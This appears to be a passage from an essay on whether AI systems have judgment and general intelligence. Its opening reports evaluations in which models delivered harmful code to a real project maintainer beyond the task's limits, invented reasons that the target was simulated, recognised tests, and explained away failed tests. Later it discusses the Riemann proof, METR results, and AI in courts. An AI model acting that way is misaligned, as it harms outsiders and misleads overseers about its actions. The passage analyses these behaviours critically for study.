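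The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues stress those three, which is understandable for a safety institute, but the 22 runs in which the model stopped are also informative. The new section largely repeated facts already in the summary and added an order. The order made a large difference after the facts alone had made none, although the fact that the maintainer was a real person should have been enough to stop the model.

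Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fake. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. It sometimes argued that a responsible exercise would never target a real stranger, so this person had to be part of the exercise. By that reasoning, any target would be acceptable. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

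Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a gap between their answers and their actions. They often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

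In a larger test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Three newer Claude models did so in 1 percent or fewer. However, the newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognizing the test.

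GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it correctly said that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its actions still broke the limits of the task, but they are poor evidence of how it would treat someone it believed was real.

### Leaving out the missing file

An agent can also fail to be faithful to the facts in a much more ordinary way. Suppose an agent on a hospital ward has to check three files for allergies but can't find one of the files. If it writes "no allergies found", that may be literally true, but the doctor will assume the agent checked all three.

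Anthropic found mild faults of a similar kind when it searched the records of Mythos 5's training. A classifier flagged between 1.7 and 3.4 percent of the episodes, depending on the stage of training, because the model had recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it. In about a tenth of the flagged episodes, the model explained away a failure, for example by dismissing a failed test as an unrelated glitch when it couldn't work out the cause. The model had noticed the problem, so this looks more like poor practical judgment than an inability to see it.

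### No judgment, bad judgment or weak will?

These incidents might show that the systems have no judgment at all. If so, we would expect what they say and do to depend on the words in front of them, with no stable view of the situation connecting the two. Some results fit this well. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when Anthropic's reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Someone who understood why the limit mattered shouldn't need another reminder so soon.

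But the research model sometimes stopped when the company named was real, though no one had told it to, and never stopped when the name was fictional. It usually carried on even when the company was real, so its response to the facts was weak, but it wasn't just following an instruction.

Another possibility is that the systems do judge, but badly. Their errors could then be wishful thinking, which is possible only for something that could have weighed the evidence properly. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees is wrong about every feverish patient, but it isn't capable of wishful thinking. If this reading is right, the systems should judge correctly once they are no longer under pressure to finish the task. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 fit this prediction. So does the research model. When Anthropic replayed it with permission to abandon the task without penalty if its environment had failed,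 it gave up every time, within four turns of losing its original target.

This evidence shows that the models could tell signs of reality from signs of simulation. Whether this amounts to judgment depends on which of the four ways of being wrong one thinks judgment requires. A simple classifier could also sort the signs, but Haugeland would want a system to be ready to give up its whole picture of the situation as an exercise.

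Training may also explain the bias. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments really are simulations, so its models may assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. A model that always errs in this direction might then be acting out of habit rather than reasoning towards the conclusion it needed.

The third possibility is weakness of will, which Aristotle called *akrasia*. A tired nurse may know that she ought to check the bracelet and still not do it. AISI's replay seems to show the same thing, because Mythos 5 said that the attack was harmful and attacked anyway. But it said this when the researchers questioned it instead of letting it continue. When they also questioned it after each turn of an attack, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although almost nothing it had seen since the start supported this.

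Weakness of will means judging correctly what one should do and then acting against that judgment, and there is little sign that the models did this. In the replays where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Mythos 5 never did severe harm while stating that both the systems and the people were real. It was more like someone who wants to drive home and therefore concludes that they are sober, which is bad judgment rather than weakness of will.

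Aristotle thought that people overcome by a strong desire can recite the right principles as an actor speaks lines, without really knowing them at that moment. If the model's answers about harm were like that, they would not be evidence that it had reached a verdict, and it might still have none.

Researchers could tell these readings apart by asking the model mid-run whether the target is real and leaving its answer in the record as it continues. A weak-willed agent would keep saying that the target was real and attack it anyway. A biased judge would find a new reason to doubt that the target was real, as Mythos 5 often did when Anthropic challenged it. If the model had no view of the situation, its answer should affect its actions only while the answer is recent, or not at all.

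To separate bias from habit, researchers could test a model when the convenient conclusion is that something is real, rather than simulated. The model might have to order from a supplier whose website shows clear signs of being a mock-up, and be able to finish the task only if the website is real. A model that believes whatever lets it finish would insist that the website is real. A model that had merely learned to expect simulations would correctly call it a mock-up, but would wrongly say the same about a real website.

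## Does general intelligence require judgment?

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project and later gave researchers one bad reason after another for thinking the stranger was simulated. Four months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. If one person had done both, we would call them brilliant but badly lacking in judgment.

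Whether we should also call them generally intelligent depends on what general intelligence is. It may be competence at many kinds of task. Or it may depend on judgment, because only judgment lets competence extend to cases nobody foresaw. Brian Cantwell Smith held a third view, that we should hold intelligence to the standard of judgment, however many tasks a system can do.

### Breadth and depth

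A common informal definition of general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks started from this definition and argued that LLMs already have general intelligence. They take it to combine breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, with depth, meaning doing well in those domains. According to Erika Johnson, who reported on the commentary for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of working, or abilities beyond any human's.

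Chen and his co-authors base their argument on how we judge whether other people understand. We infer it from what people say, what they do and which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads, and no single test decides the matter. The co-authors sort this evidence into three levels, from lowest to highest: ordinary literacy and conversation, expert performance such as winning olympiad medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They thought LLMs had reached the first two, which is more evidence than we require from a stranger. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

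Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their answers to objections, and philosophers argue about them in the comments below it.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and his co-authors | Difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs have no model of the world | Having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if things were different | A system might predict correctly without understanding what its predictions are about |
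| LLMs have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent | Hawking had a body, and had learned about the world with it |
| LLMs don't set their own goals | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent | It might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent |
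| LLMs state falsehoods confidently | So do people, who have false memories and biases | People can often say where they are likely to be wrong |
| LLMs need far more examples than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | Learning from few examples may matter most when a situation is new |

The oracle is the most relevant of these to judgment. If asked, it would correctly say that a patient is allergic to penicillin, but if nobody asked, it would let the nurse inject the drug. It could be excellent at theoretical judgment, and even at advising people what to do, without deciding to do anything itself. Chen and his co-authors accept this. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but not for intelligence. They see judging well as one competence among many, which a system can have without being committed to anything or caring about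 anything.

### The right answers from a very large table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments that the definition fails. In principle, a large enough look-up table could pair every possible conversation with a sensible next reply. It would pass any typed test, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would have to cover about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good answers alone don't amount to intelligence.

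He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that LLMs are unintelligent. Millière and Buckner point out that LLMs produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. So an LLM must be doing something other than looking up its answers. Maudlin says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but he assumes that they are unintelligent.

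Maudlin's better argument is about evidence. In a grocery store, we can tell at a glance that a fruit is real. If we learned that skilled people had spent years making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, a person's conversation is good evidence of intelligence partly because we know that the person has a human brain. Developers train LLMs to imitate human writing, so we should want more evidence from them than from a stranger. We can get it by testing them on new problems and examining their internal states, and we may still find that they are intelligent.

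### Cases that nobody foresaw

In another comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry its knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and adapt as it pursues them. This is close to the view that judgment is what makes competence general. Kant's regress suggests an argument for it:

1. Rules and examples cover a limited range of cases.
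2. A competence is general only if it extends beyond that range.
3. Extending it takes the ability to see what a new case calls for, and no further rule can replace this ability.
4. That ability is judgment, so general competence requires judgment.

The conclusion is plausible if "judgment" means only this ability. But then Chen and his co-authors could accept it, since they never said that an LLM could be generally intelligent while failing at everything new. If "judgment" means Haugeland's existential commitment or Smith's care, the argument doesn't show that general competence requires it. That would require showing that only a system with commitment or care can deal with new cases.

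It is also hard to say which cases are new. Sceptics often say that LLMs can handle cases that lie among their training examples (interpolation) but not cases beyond them (extrapolation). A reply in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* points out that when cases vary in many ways, almost every new one counts as extrapolation. Suppose a case has 1,000 independent features, and each has a 99 percent chance of falling within the range seen in training. The chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. By that measure, nearly every patient a nurse meets is new. A case's novelty matters only if it should change the decision, and recognizing this already takes judgment.

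### What METR's tasks test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

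Nobody can write out every step of a 27-hour task in advance. A model has to choose an approach, notice when it isn't working and decide whether to repair it or start again. If judgment is the ability to deal with what the instructions leave out, these models have a good deal of it. But the answers were checkable, so a program can score each attempt, and models can practise such tasks in training by trial and error.

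METR also tested models on tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

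These results are the best support here for the view that competence without judgment has limits. They also fit a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. He wrote after the Riemann proof that he expected its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which does not include designing a useful test.

But a simpler explanation is that models are worse at what they have had less chance to practise. People also learn slowly when feedback is late or unclear. Most people couldn't design a test that METR's specialists would find useful, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train a model on many test designs scored by experts, then ask it to design a kind of test not included in the training. If lack of practice was the problem, the training should help with the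 new kind too. If the model improved only on designs like the ones it had seen, something else would be missing.

A smaller episode shows one way to miss the point of a question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Claude later recognized that its biggest mistake was not wondering whether someone was asking because it had already happened. The low number was defensible, since forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035 a week before the announcement. But a nurse whose colleague suddenly asks how likely it is that a patient got the wrong drug would go and check on the patient, because the question itself suggests that something may have happened.

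### Who chose the line of attack?

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the infinitely many points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one particular line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two independently written checking programs accepted it without errors.

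The checking is a clear case of what Smith called reckoning. A checking program applies rules to symbols, which doesn't require understanding what a prime number is. However, it can't establish that the final statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis rather than something easier to prove. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists this question among four that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed a week earlier. Someone has to compare the formal statement with what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

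The proof was a joint effort. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Claude suggested, for example, repeating a certain construction √X times for a sum of length X, a choice that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between these months of expert guidance and hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that Claude can do extraordinary mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can choose a direction by itself.

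An earlier result is better evidence of that. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested claims against known zeros, searched for counterexamples and refereed one another's work. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a way to combine several recent papers with one from 2000. This raised the proven minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

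Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one of these copies for three and a half hours. Another Claude had assigned the copy an idea to develop. The copy found that the idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way that was not in its instructions. We would readily call this good judgment in a human researcher.

Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going", but this mattered because Claude had doubted that it could make progress. Deciding whether to persist is a large part of choosing a line of research, and here a person made that decision, although he couldn't assess the mathematics. He may have judged the model's ability better than the model did, or he may have been lucky.

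### Is choosing a line of research reckoning?

One could describe all of this as search, since the model generates ideas, estimates how promising each one is, tries the best and updates its estimates. Chess programs choose moves in roughly this way, and few people think those programs exercise judgment. But human mathematicians also try ideas and drop the ones that fail, so calling the process search doesn't settle whether the searcher understands what the ideas are about.

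Smith has a better reason not to be impressed by the mathematics. He thought the hard part of intelligence was registration, or dividing the world into objects. In number theory, definitions already specify the objects, at least those in the original problem. A zero of the zeta function has no blurred edges, unlike an island in an aerial photograph. We should therefore expect reckoning to go furthest in mathematics. A spectacular proof is compatible with Smith's view, since he never said reckoning would be weak.

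Research on AI is less tidy, so Anthropic's estimate of Claude's part in it might be a harder test. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude's estimated share had risen from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The rise is striking even if the exact number is wrong. But Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. Leading a piece of work can also mean carrying it through after someone else has decided that it is worth doing. We would also need to know how well Claude chooses what to work on, which the estimate doesn't measure.

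Choosing well in research requires questioning one's measures as well as estimating which project will succeed. Suppose an AI agent leads a project to make chatbots more honest, and measures honesty with a set of test questions. The scores rise every week for two months, but then the agent notices that the chatbots have learned to refuse any question that looks like a test. The agent could keep raising the score, or it could report that the test no longer measures honesty, discard the apparent progress and look for a better measure. If it discarded the test, it would be questioning its own way of dividing up the world, which Smith said a system with judgment must be able to do.

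### Can reckoning explain every success?

If every new achievement turns out to need only reckoning, we might suspect that "reckoning" just means whatever computers can do. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who reviewed Smith's book in 2023, gives some history that supports this. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people admired feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet considered calculation the foundation of all intellectual operations, including judgment. Once machines could calculate, people commonly dismissed calculation as mindless. In the 1920s, fourteen experts defined intelligence in terms of abstract thinking, problem solving, adapting to new environments and the capacity to learn. AI now shows all of these to an impressive degree, and newer definitions emphasize something else.

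Changing a definition is sometimes legitimate. People may have believed that arithmetic required understanding, then learned from calculators that it didn't. But this counts as a discovery about arithmetic only if we have some independent reason to think that the calculator doesn't understand. We have one, since a calculator can't do anything with a sum except produce the answer. It can't recognize that a restaurant bill of $4,000 for two must be a mistake. The same reason doesn't apply to a system that can explain a proof, look for errors in it and recommend that a human expert check it.

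Smith's claim can take two forms. The first is that systems that only reckon will fail to do certain things, such as abandon a measure that no longer measures anything. This version is testable if its defenders name the failures in advance and accept the result. Some of what Smith wrote is specific enough to test, including his example of the swapped USB sticks.

In the other form of the claim, a system could succeed at everything and still only reckon, because nothing matters to it. No achievement could refute this version. That doesn't make it false or meaningless, since philosophers can argue for or against a claim about what judgment is. But defenders who don't count successes such as the Riemann proof against it can't count failures such as 60 useless test designs as evidence for it.

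The view that judgment makes competence general is stronger because it predicts failures. It also implies that a system has judgment if it keeps handling unforeseen cases well, including those where no program could score the answer. By that standard, forecasting results suggest that models have some judgment, and their inconsistency on easy questions suggests that it is uneven.

### A standard that people also fail

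Smith called judgment an ideal to which human thinking aspires. Pamuk's main criticism is that this ideal is too demanding to be a useful measure of machines. People often decide carelessly, selfishly or out of habit. Institutions do too, and they were replacing judgment with technical calculation long before machine learning. Smith admitted that public debate falls short of his ideal, but he took our complaints about the debate as a sign that we haven't forgotten it. Pamuk finds this hardly reassuring. If people regularly fail to exercise judgment, their capacity for it is a weak reason to keep them in charge.

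She also notes that Smith doesn't defend his ideal against rival ideals. A utilitarian thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences, and might welcome a machine that calculates them more accurately than people do. On that view, there may be no sharp division between problems that require judgment and problems that require only reckoning.

A defender of Smith could reply that a standard can be useful even if nobody fully meets it. No witness remembers everything accurately, but accuracy is still the right standard for testimony. An ideal of judgment also lets us say what is wrong when an official follows a form that plainly doesn't fit the case. The official can recognize the failure and do better, which is part of why it matters that people have the capacity for judgment. But this reply defends judgment as an ideal for everyone, and doesn't show that judgment is necessary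 for being intelligent at all.

Pamuk also objects that the standard doesn't settle where we should use AI. Smith thought that until AI is genuinely intelligent, we should use it only when we are prepared to take responsibility for every step it takes and all the data it relies on. Pamuk proposes comparing how often people and machines go wrong, and how bad the results are. Suppose people get 8 decisions in 100 wrong and a machine gets 5 wrong, but the machine's mistakes are three times as harmful. The machine then does more harm overall, since 5 × 3 is more than 8. If its mistakes were no worse than people's, we would do better to use it, whether or not it had judgment.

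Pamuk wonders whether approaching the question this way shows that she already thinks in the algorithmic way Smith feared. Smith could argue that someone has to decide what counts as a mistake, and how bad it is, before anyone can count mistakes. He could add that past error rates are a poor guide to a kind of case that has never come up. Both points are good, but Pamuk's comparison is still the right one for many routine decisions.

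### A case about a deposit

Suppose a tenant moves out with two weeks' notice, but her lease says that tenants who give less than two months' notice lose their deposit. She left because mould was making her child ill, but she had complained about it only by phone. The court gives the papers to an LLM, which drafts a ruling for the landlord and cites the right cases.

The philosopher and law professor Brian Leiter writes on Leiter Reports that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to their training on written decisions, which leave out grounds that often decide a case, especially on appeal. An experienced judge might sense that something was wrong with this flat, ask about the phone calls and find a legal reason to return the deposit. So the draft may show a lack of practical judgment. But unwritten grounds can also include a dislike of tenants or being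 in a hurry, and missing those would not make a model's decisions worse.

Suppose the models improve, and experts consistently prefer a model's rulings to a judge's without knowing who wrote which. That would be good evidence that the model decides such cases well, and it would strengthen the argument for calling it intelligent. But it wouldn't settle whether the court should let the model decide, because there are two reasons for caution about even a very intelligent system. If every court used the same model, a blind spot about mould would affect thousands of tenants rather than just those in one judge's courtroom. The tenant may also be entitled to a decision from someone whom the public can question and remove.

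Trust doesn't always require intelligence, either. Many courts assign cases to judges by lot. A random draw understands nothing, so nobody can persuade it to send a case to a friendly judge, and that is why people trust it. Which decisions need more than a random draw is partly a political question. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh connects judgment with understanding other people's points of view in a shared world. Pamuk draws on his work to suggest that political decisions might require judgment, while reckoning is enough for purely technical ones. By that test, a draw can assign the case, but someone who can see both the tenant's side and the landlord's should decide whether a sick child excuses short notice.

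Courts could also divide the work between an LLM and a human judge. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, examine an arrangement in which the LLM helps write the opinion and the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. This makes clear who answers for the ruling, but it brings human judgment to the case only if the judge has time to doubt the draft. A judge with four minutes per draft will probably never learn about the phone calls, and the tenant won't know whether the judge ever considered her case.
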